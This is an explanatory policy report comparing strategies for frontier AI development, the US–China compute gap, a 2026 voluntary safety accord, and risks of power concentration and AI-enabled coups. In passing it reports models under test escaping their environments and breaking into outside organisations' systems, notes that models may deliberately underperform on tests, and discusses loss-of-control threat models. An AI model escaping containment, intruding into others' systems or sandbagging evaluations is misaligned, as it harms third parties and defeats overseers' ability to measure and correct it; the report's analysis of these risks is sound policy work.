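# Strategic options for frontier AI: unrestricted scaling, governed development and a broad societal response

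## Frontier AI and the three options for its development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A few companies build them. The leading American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Researchers, companies and governments have published many competing plans for how frontier AI should be developed, and most are versions or mixtures of three options. Under unrestricted scaling, developers build frontier AI with no binding limit on its pace, size or use beyond ordinary law. Under governed development, developers face enforceable limits on when and how they may train, use or release models. A broad societal response focuses on strengthening the institutions, infrastructure and people that AI affects, whatever the pace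 of development.

### How developers build frontier models

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers feed in text, code and images, and a program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have brought the model's predictions closer to the real data. In later rounds, developers give the model tasks and reward good answers. Training and running a model both require compute, the capacity of specialised chips that developers install in data centres, sometimes by the hundred thousand. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

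More compute generally makes a model more capable, and developers have been gaining it in several ways at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates the yearly growth from each. The computation that chips deliver per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for a decade. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computation, contributes a factor of about three a year, or six by one recent estimate. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten. "Effective compute" therefore grows about tenfold a year, and ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. How much more capable this would make models is much less certain, and the researchers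 allow for anything between linear and exponential gains.

Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a given computing task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This affects all three options, because small firms and individuals will later be able to do what only the richest companies can do now, and a legal limit set in chips or dollars will become looser every year unless lawmakers tighten it.

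Developers now often run models as AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work towards a goal over many steps, often alongside other agents. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI systems had done by 2026. In one run, a system rewrote a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks. Another run produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force.

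Most American frontier models stay on their developers' servers, where the company can monitor their use, change them or switch them off. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that they were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Buyers like their price, customisability and near-frontier performance, and the committee found no American open-weight competitor of similar price and quality.

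### AI research done by AI

The growth rates above are from a period when people did nearly all the research. They would not stay constant under recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national-security proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company, describes a hypothetical developer whose AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Running 10,000 copies of it would, on paper, provide the labour of a million researchers. The paper assumes an overall speed-up of only tenfold, which leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks such as experiments that must wait for chips. Even at that rate, a decade of AI development would take a year.

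In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, whereas in hyperbolic growth, which Genewein and colleagues discuss, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. In the simplest case, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. No physical quantity grows this way for long, because shortages and other frictions bend the curve into an S shape, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

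Even a tenfold speed-up would make policymaking difficult. A law that takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress at the old rate. A company or country that was six months ahead of a rival when its progress sped up could be five years ahead, measured at the old rate, before the rival's speed-up began.

How close is this? Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are sceptical of most forecasts. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. The test is demanding, though. An agent that cannot take a project alone from question to finished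 paper might still write the code, run the experiments and watch the training runs for a human-led team. Genewein and colleagues think the automation of AI research has only just begun, but they point out that the loop does not need full automation. One form of it is AI that makes better training data for the next model, which they think is plausibly happening already.

### The United States and China in December 2026

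American companies lead Chinese ones in frontier AI, but the size of the lead depends on how it is measured. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put it at six to nine months. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says Chinese models trail by "several months or more". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

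These figures are compatible, because a gap in test scores shrinks as every model nears the top of the scale, even if Chinese developers still reach each score half a year after American ones. All such comparisons are limited to models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that companies keep private. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, chiefly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The committee is a party to the rivalry and has reasons to reach that conclusion, but if it is right, a slowdown in American releases would slow some Chinese developers too.

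The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. The total was 286 megawatts across four buildings with dense cooling, three of them already running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, plus 8,000 of an older type. In total, they estimated that Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

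Horinger had about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI had raised the estimate on its *Colossus 2* page to 1.475 million H100-equivalents. This lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%, and the share would be below a tenth even at the top of the confidence interval. These figures compare single sites, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. For the United States and China as a whole, Wang gives a ratio of roughly seven to one. The gap is larger in chip production, where Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei.

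The Horinger figure can also be used to estimate China's lag in years. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. China's big sites are more than two years behind by this measure, but its models are less than a year behind. Distillation and good engineering on scarce chips may each explain part of the difference. A large advantage in compute has so far given American developers a fairly short lead in models.

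More than one project uses the biggest site, Colossus 2. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but its direct competitor Anthropic also runs models there.

### Defining the options

Two questions separate the three options. Who sets the pace of development? And what do people rely on when something goes wrong?

Under unrestricted scaling, developers decide how fast to proceed, taking into account their rivals, investors and customers. When something goes wrong, people rely on the developer to fix its product, on the courts to apply ordinary law, and on defenders whose AI is as good as the attackers'.

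In governed development, a public authority, or a group of states bound by an agreement, sets a limit, and developers are free to act within it. People rely on that authority's power to stop a training run, delay a release or order a model withdrawn from use. The limit must be binding because a company's promise to slow down may be sincere and useful, but the company can drop it if a competitor pulls ahead.

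Supporters of a broad societal response rely on the ability of hospitals, banks, utilities, courts and everyone else to withstand harm and recover from it. This option does not itself specify how fast frontier AI should be developed.

The three options would handle a new model that is very good at finding software flaws differently. Under unrestricted scaling, its developer would add filters against misuse and sell the model to security teams. Under governed development, an authority might hold back general release until the makers of important software have repaired the flaws. A societal response would include paying water companies to replace old control systems that nobody can patch. A country could plausibly do two of these at the same time.

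### Sorting the published plans

Four publications classify plans for frontier AI in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues list three strategies before proposing a fourth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting frontier development, describes four trajectories in its *Summary* of a paper it first published in May 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends Plan A and contrasts it with Plans B, C, D and S. Kapoor and colleagues draw a chart with two axes. The table applies the two questions to the plans that these groups describe in most detail.

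| Source | Plan | Who sets the pace | What people rely on when something goes wrong | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Hands-off | Developers | Defenders with equally good AI | Unrestricted scaling |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Voluntary moratorium | Developers and states, by promise | Everyone's willingness to stop | Unrestricted scaling until someone can enforce it |
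| Hendrycks and colleagues | Monopoly | Usually one state | Its lead over rivals | Disputed (see below) |
| MIRI | Light-Touch | Developers | Defensive technology and late government help | Unrestricted scaling |
| MIRI | US National Project | The US government | Its lead over rivals | Disputed (see below) |
| MIRI | Threat of Sabotage | Rival states | Attacks on the offending project | Borderline governed development |
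| MIRI | Off Switch and Halt | States, by agreement | The power to shut projects down | Governed development, strictest form |
| AI Futures Project | Plan A | The US, China and other states, by agreement | Open research and enforced limits | Governed development |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutional reform and resilience | Left open | Institutions and a broad set of defences | Broad societal response |

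The moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues describe does not count as governed development here, because nothing enforces it and the pace of development would not change. They define it as voluntary and without means of verification, and they reject it on those grounds, since militaries want the hazardous capabilities that are supposed to trigger the pause. Their version of the hands-off strategy is also more extreme than most positions in practical politics. They describe its supporters as opposing even export controls on chips and wanting American companies to keep releasing the weights of advanced models openly. Many people who resist rules on American developers accept rules on Chinese ones.

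Sabotage threats are also hard to classify. Under such threats, each state holds back because it expects others to disable any project that gets too far ahead. Force backs this limit, so it meets the definition of governed development, but no authority writes the rules or hears appeals. Hendrycks and colleagues base their Multipolar Strategy on this kind of deterrence. They add tight control of chips and model weights, to keep them from terrorists, and a push for national competitiveness. They therefore recommend both limits and fast growth.

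In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks) until 2040. Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. The other four plans represent the main ways in which the US could respond, or fail to. Plan S is a strict form of governed development, since one variant would dismantle the supply chain that makes AI chips. The classification of Plans B, C and D depends on whether the US government's response includes a binding limit on American developers. If the government fails to respond, companies set the pace, which amounts to unrestricted scaling regardless of intent.

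Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, complains in the follow-up post *Plan A* that nobody has worked through how the rival proposals would unfold in comparable detail. The complaint is fair, and the missing detail makes the proposals harder to compare, because the drawbacks of an abstract plan are harder to see.

Unlike the other lists, the chart by Kapoor and colleagues places people on two axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take downstream bottlenecks such as clinical trials, regulation and the habits of organisations. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation, and want to slow AI down because of it. People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want technology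 to fit around them, score low on the first axis and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both.

The chart sorts beliefs about AI, but people with the same beliefs can want opposite policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain how. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress, but think humans will lose control of the result. That disagreement about control is enough to lead the first group to favour a race and the second to favour a halt. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a great deal of work without overturning the basic order of economies and states, so they have less reason to want a race or a halt, and a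 societal response suits them well. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge.

### A state-led race

The Monopoly strategy and the US National Project are nearly the same plan. In both, the government takes charge of domestic AI development, perhaps in one central project, guards the research closely, keeps chips from rivals and tries to reach superintelligence first. In the version that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise, the US government invokes the Defense Production Act to channel chips to a compound in the desert.

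From inside the country, a state-run project looks like strict governed development, because the state decides who may train a model and who may see it. From outside, the project has no limit, and its controls are meant to make it go faster than anyone else's. It counts as governed development if someone outside the project, such as a court, a legislature or a treaty partner, can and would make it wait. Otherwise it is unrestricted scaling with the state as the developer, and the following sections treat it that way.

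Supporters could argue that a government with a comfortable lead could use some of it to proceed more cautiously, but that government would decide how much to use and would need to know how large the lead was. MIRI doubts that it could know this, because models may deliberately underperform on tests and capabilities may improve faster than the tests do. A lead of six to nine months, uncertain by several months in either direction, would leave little time for safety work.

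Hendrycks and colleagues mention a less popular variant, a "CERN for AI", in which an international consortium leads development. This would be governed development in the full sense if the consortium included the main rivals and could hold its members to a limit. If it were instead a group of allies competing against China, development would still be a race.

### A halt

A halt, at the other end, still counts as a form of development because the halts proposed are mostly narrower and more conditional than the word suggests. MIRI would stop frontier AI until researchers understand AI well enough to build powerful systems safely, but would let many other AI activities continue, including narrow systems for biology and medicine. Like a waiting period, which is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to build more capable ones, this halt is temporary. It differs in that it applies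 to everyone at the frontier and ends when the science is good enough instead of on a set date.

MIRI also distinguishes the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. It uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for monitoring AI development and shutting it down: knowledge of where the chips are, inspectors, and an agreement on what counts as a violation. A government could support building one without intending to use it. Plan A needs much of the same infrastructure to keep development slow, but it lets companies in several countries continue scaling towards superintelligence at a pace the agreement allows, whereas under a halt nobody does so until the parties agree to resume.

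A permanent ban would not count as governed development as defined here, because there would be no frontier development to govern. Dismantling the chip supply chain would be close to a permanent ban, because the participants could not quickly reverse it.

### How the options combine

A broad societal response does not depend on a particular pace of AI development, so it can accompany either of the other two options. A halt would even make such a response easier, and MIRI lists time to adapt to labour disruption and new weapons among the benefits of a long moratorium. Unrestricted scaling and governed development conflict only when they apply to the same activity in the same place at the same time. A country can, for example, leave training unrestricted but restrict release, or license only large models.

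A country can also limit its rivals' AI development without limiting its own. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urges American policymakers to tighten controls on the compute that reaches Chinese labs, disrupt distillation of American models and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. These measures would affect the pace of development in China but would not by themselves slow American companies.

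Broader packages combine all three options. The economics newsletter Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes measures to increase transparency, make society more resilient to disruption, extend the American lead over China and keep international cooperation possible. The argument for a longer lead is that it allows more time to manage risks and gives the US more leverage in negotiations. This may be true, but Chinese officials would see the chip controls before any restraint, and might well conclude that the US was racing.

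Some combinations of the options fail because an early step makes a later one impossible. If a government lets a company publish the weights of a frontier model, it cannot then put that model under a waiting period, because other people already have copies. Other measures can be combined without this problem. For example, a government can pay for better hospital security this year while it debates a treaty, and it loses nothing if the treaty comes late.

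## The case for unrestricted scaling

The most committed supporters of unrestricted scaling call themselves accelerationists. Many more people in AI companies, venture capital and the US government hold a milder version of the view. They often favour voluntary safety work but do not want anyone to have the power to hold back frontier AI.

### The argument

The main moral argument for unrestricted scaling is that even a month's delay loses lives and wealth that nobody can recover, because better AI could find new drugs, raise productivity and speed up science. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this furthest in a 2023 manifesto, where he called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented a form of murder. President Trump emphasizes the economic gains. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'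 AI development*, that he expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and promised never to stifle it.

Supporters also think that people learn about risks by building and using systems. Nobody in 2015 could have written a useful list of the ways today's AI agents go wrong, and a pause would only delay the discovery of the next faults. For the same reason, they expect early rules to be based on wrong guesses about the dangers, and to stay in force long after engineers know better. The rules would also protect the biggest developers, because start-ups could not afford the lawyers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an international summit in New Delhi that he favours regulating AI sector by sector, according to the news site MeriTalk. Under that approach, a medical regulator might set rules for AI in hospitals, but nobody would license the underlying model.

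If regulators do not restrain AI companies, competition has to. Customers can leave a company that abuses them, and defenders can buy AI as good as the attackers'. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, supporters of the hands-off strategy oppose export controls on chips for a similar reason: they think the controls would concentrate power and could lead to a one-world government.

Another premise is that if the United States slows down alone, China will take the lead. Trump has said that the race will have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". This concern about China can persuade people who are not convinced by the other premises, because someone who wishes that nobody would build superintelligence may still want their own country to build it first.

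### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) turned much of this into policy. In the foreword, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, and the first recommendations are to remove red tape and "onerous regulation". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, saw it as a deepening split with the Biden administration's focus on safety. According to Time, the three executive orders that came with the plan would speed up permits for large AI infrastructure, promote exports of American models and stop federal agencies from buying AI with a partisan slant. Under this policy, developers would set the pace, but the government would still take an active role as a promoter and buyer of AI.

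By September 2026, unrestricted scaling was harder to defend in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

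On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

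The accord fits on one page and has four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them in the most detail. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to dates for each layer at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
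|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
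| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The order is a little odd, since the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards to audit.

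The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. One sentence of the accord says the steps may be turned into law "over time", but the precedent is discouraging. In 2023 AI companies made similar promises to the Biden administration, including tests of their models by outsiders. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later, Trump's accord still leaves those regulations to the future.

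Even people who welcomed the accord disagreed about whether it was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated it as the job done, with Amodei, who signed it but called it only "a start". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance presented working with AI companies as preferable to regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord left room for innovation in safety as well as in capability, but his colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of each incident would grow as models improved.

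### Promises or governance?

Companies make promises under the accord, but it leaves development unrestricted. Nobody can use it to stop a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model. It also sets no limit on pace, so a company could pass every audit and still train the largest model it could pay for. If Congress wrote the four layers into law, the result would be a mild form of governed development, with enforceable rules on how companies train and release models but not on when they do so.

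The nearest thing to an enforcer is the task force that Trump announced in October, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised an independent audit could plausibly face a case. But the case would punish the false claim, so a company that admitted to skipping the audit would not face one. The task force may also lack a settled position. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet.

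Still, the December dates make the promises more useful. Journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and refusing to answer would be embarrassing. That puts some pressure on companies trying to win public trust, but probably not enough to make one give up a model that would put it ahead of its competitors.

### What delay costs

The argument that delaying AI does harm is stronger than critics tend to admit, and rough arithmetic helps show its limits. About 60 million people die each year. If the next generation of AI would prevent one death in a hundred, a rule that postpones it by six months would result in about 300,000 deaths that AI could have prevented.

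Suppose the same delay also makes a catastrophe that kills everyone slightly less likely. With about eight billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability by 300,000 in eight billion, or about one in 27,000. Even if the new AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the delay would lead to 30 million more deaths and break even at a reduction of about 0.4 percentage points. Many people on both sides of the debate put the total risk well above that. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a much stricter standard from the Manhattan Project. Its scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

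These sums include only people alive today and treat all deaths as equally bad. More importantly, they are based on the assumption that the delay lowers the risk. Defenders of fast development can fairly reply that six months in which companies just wait, or in which a more careless developer catches up, might achieve nothing. Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to explain what people would do with the time.

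Advocates of unrestricted scaling also tend to credit new frontier models with benefits that come from existing AI. A clinic that has not yet adopted last year's model loses nothing if next year's model is late. A limit on training new models takes away only the benefits that available models cannot provide, and only from the date when people would have started using the new ones. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe can make a delay less harmful, but not always. If trial centres already have more drug candidates than they can test, a short delay in finding the next one may do no harm. But if a promising drug can go straight into a ten-year trial, finding it six months later means that patients get it six months later.

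The argument that scaling creates wealth needs the same scrutiny. Rugaber and colleagues report that investment in data centres has sped up the American economy and lifted the stock market. Much of that growth comes from construction and equipment orders, which contribute to it regardless of how the data centres are used. Data centres can also run existing models for more users, so a limit on new training would remove only some of the demand for them.

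### When trial and error works

The incidents of 2026 support the claim that people learn by building. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. It learned this by running the models. A few weeks after the latest disclosure, the accord included a clause about models that hack. However, the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in the tests.

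Learning also requires someone to act on what they find. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company had the information and did not act on it. It did better that same week, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

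Trial and error has made aircraft very safe because investigators can study a crash and airlines can ground the other planes. It fails when the first serious error cannot be undone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fully automated AI research is such a case. Safeguards for current models are only partly reliable, nobody can test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster, and if people lose control they cannot return to a safer arrangement. An engineered pathogen raises a similar problem, because it can spread faster than researchers can develop a treatment. The value of learning from mistakes is therefore a good reason to test today's agents in well-sealed environments, but a much weaker reason to start a process that nobody can stop.

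Defenders reply, with some justification, that people have predicted catastrophe before and it has not come. The 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Developers have since released many such models without catastrophe.

If there had been 100 such releases, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, a clean record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above roughly 3% per release. Even a 3% chance would be alarming for a product that companies launch several times a year. The calculation also assumes that the next model is like the previous hundred, which people who fear recursive self-improvement deny. The record is evidence against the view that GPT-4's immediate successors would be fatal, but it provides little evidence about AI that does its own research.

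### Rules, competition and the courts

The worry about early rules is reasonable, because a legal limit set at the level of GPT-4 would now cover many ordinary models. This is a good reason to make rules easy to update and to apply them only to the few companies at the frontier, which can afford an audit that would bankrupt a start-up.

Large companies can still write rules when governments don't. The accord's signatories, all very large companies, agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They also have political influence. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Anyone who objects to regulation because big companies will capture it should be at least as suspicious of standards those companies set for themselves.

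Competition protects customers better than it protects everyone else. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House. This is plausible for a product's buyers, who can switch suppliers if a model deletes their files, although their choice is limited because there are so few frontier developers. The organisations that Claude models broke into could not protect themselves by switching suppliers.

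Defenders say such outsiders can turn to the courts. Ordinary liability law still applies to AI companies, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to be careful without any official having to predict what will go wrong. This works well when there is an identifiable victim, a traceable cause and a defendant who can pay, but badly for the largest harms. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a company worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a fifth of the cost, and after an existential catastrophe no one would be left to sue. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who criticised the accord's vague language, also wants "robust legal liability", so part of the disagreement is over whether present law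 is strong enough.

### Speed or a lead?

The premise about China supports keeping a lead, but not going as fast as possible. The United States can also keep its lead by slowing China, as Anthropic proposes, so accelerationists who would sell chips to anyone are giving up one of the most effective ways to stay ahead. Faster American releases also give Chinese developers better models to distil.

A single three-month delay would use up between a third and a half of a six-to-nine-month lead. But if American progress permanently slowed to half its former pace while China kept up its own, an eight-month lead would be gone in sixteen months. Defenders of unrestricted scaling are therefore right that a country cannot slow down alone indefinitely without losing its lead, but this is not an argument against a short delay for a specific purpose.

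On the day of the accord, Trump said that America was "leading by a lot" and gave this as his reason for not wanting to do much with China, although the two governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents. But the case for hurrying depends on the lead being small, because a large lead would leave America time to be cautious.

The value of speed also depends on what the first country to build superintelligence would gain. If it could dominate all the others, rushing ahead might simply bring forward the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. If it could not, and countries compete for decades through their economies and armed forces, then how widely they use AI may matter more than who has the best model in a given month.

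Defenders of unrestricted scaling can reply that the lead over Chinese companies may be smaller than it looks, because those companies may be keeping some of their work private. That is a good reason to keep a margin and to spend more on measuring the lead.

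## Concentration of power

The most common objection to unrestricted scaling is that it would leave a few people with too much power. Concentration of power is a shift that lets a few people or organizations impose their will with little need for others' consent or cooperation. Size alone does not meet this definition, since a company with 90% of a market has little power over customers who could easily do without it. A single official can have a great deal of power by holding the only key to a weapons system.

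### Four kinds of concentrated power

Critics often conflate four kinds of concentrated power. The first and easiest to measure is market share, where a few companies sell most of the AI or own most of the chips. The second is political power over a state, which means control of its laws, police and army regardless of what voters, courts and legislators want. The third is one state's decisive advantage over others, which lets it force terms on them that they cannot effectively resist. In the fourth, power passes from people to AI systems, so that nobody is really in charge, not even the AI's owners. This last kind fits the definition only loosely, because there may be no "few people" at the top, but it can come about in much the same way as the others.

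The four can move in opposite directions. If the US government took over the leading AI companies, their owners would lose power and the president would gain it. If American companies published the weights of all their models, the companies would lose market share and the United States would lose some of its advantage over China.

Market share matters mostly because it can lead to the other three. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) considers the fear that AI will create a permanent underclass. He thinks such a society could not last while democracy survives, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond. He worries more that democracy might not survive.

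### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The last column gives each developer's share of the combined total, about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five's total |
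|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

No company dominated AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute and that the top five developers together probably used less than half, though it expects their share to grow.

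Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so a developer can have one of the best models in the world and still need a rival's cooperation to run it.

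These figures are a year old, and the ranking may have changed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone now has more than twice the compute that SpaceXAI was using in total in December 2025, although other developers rent part of it. Among released models, too, more than one company is at the frontier.

### How a lead could turn into control

The cost of compute keeps most organisations away from the frontier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Established developers can use sales of one model to help pay for the next, but a newcomer has to raise a comparable sum before it has any customers. However, the cost of matching last year's models falls quickly, so expensive compute concentrates only the newest capabilities in a few organisations. This gives those organisations real power if the newest model can do something decisive that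 last year's cannot.

AI that improves AI could make a small lead much larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical group A that has an economic lead over group B because it is further along the same growth curve. If both grow exponentially, the ratio between their economies stays constant. If growth is instead hyperbolic, the ratio rises even if B doesn't slow down or make a mistake. For example, B might be six months behind, with the size of each economy inversely proportional to the time left before its curve would reach infinity. A is then 1.25 times as large as B when A has 24 months left and B has 30, twice as large when A has six months left, and seven times as large when A has one month left.

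Growth would flatten before then, and B might catch up once it did. The danger lies in what A does while its lead is large. The paper suggests that A could file patents on a huge scale or shape national and international regulation to make its position permanent. All of this is projection, because although AI already speeds up some research, nobody has shown that this makes capabilities grow hyperbolically.

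A person or group could also gain control through exclusive use of the strongest models. Developers already routinely use new models internally for weeks or months before release, often telling outsiders little about them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to a next-generation system with a few trusted researchers, some of whom begin to use it for personal ends. No one knows whether future models could ever make exclusive access enough to overpower a government.

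AI labour may matter most, because rulers have always needed many people to collect taxes, watch opponents and fire weapons, and those people can refuse, leak or resign. Barak imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter" that would not refuse, leak or resign if a government told it to go after the government's opponents. AI can already do much of the paperwork, but it cannot yet police a street, so surveillance and selective prosecution are likely to become easier well before rulers can do without soldiers.

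*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models failures of civilian control over armed forces, starts from the finding that executives both need and fear the institutions that use force for them. AI gives a state more capacity, but it also makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president who replaces 50,000 officials with one supplier's model has fewer people to persuade, but the supplier could be harder to replace than any of those officials.

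### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, combines these mechanisms into a theory of how a small group could seize a state. In an ordinary coup, the plotters need officers who will give the orders and soldiers who will carry them out or at least stay in barracks. Much of the outcome depends on what each unit expects the others to do. If AI does the work of these officers and soldiers, the plotters have far fewer people to win over, and fewer who might give them away.

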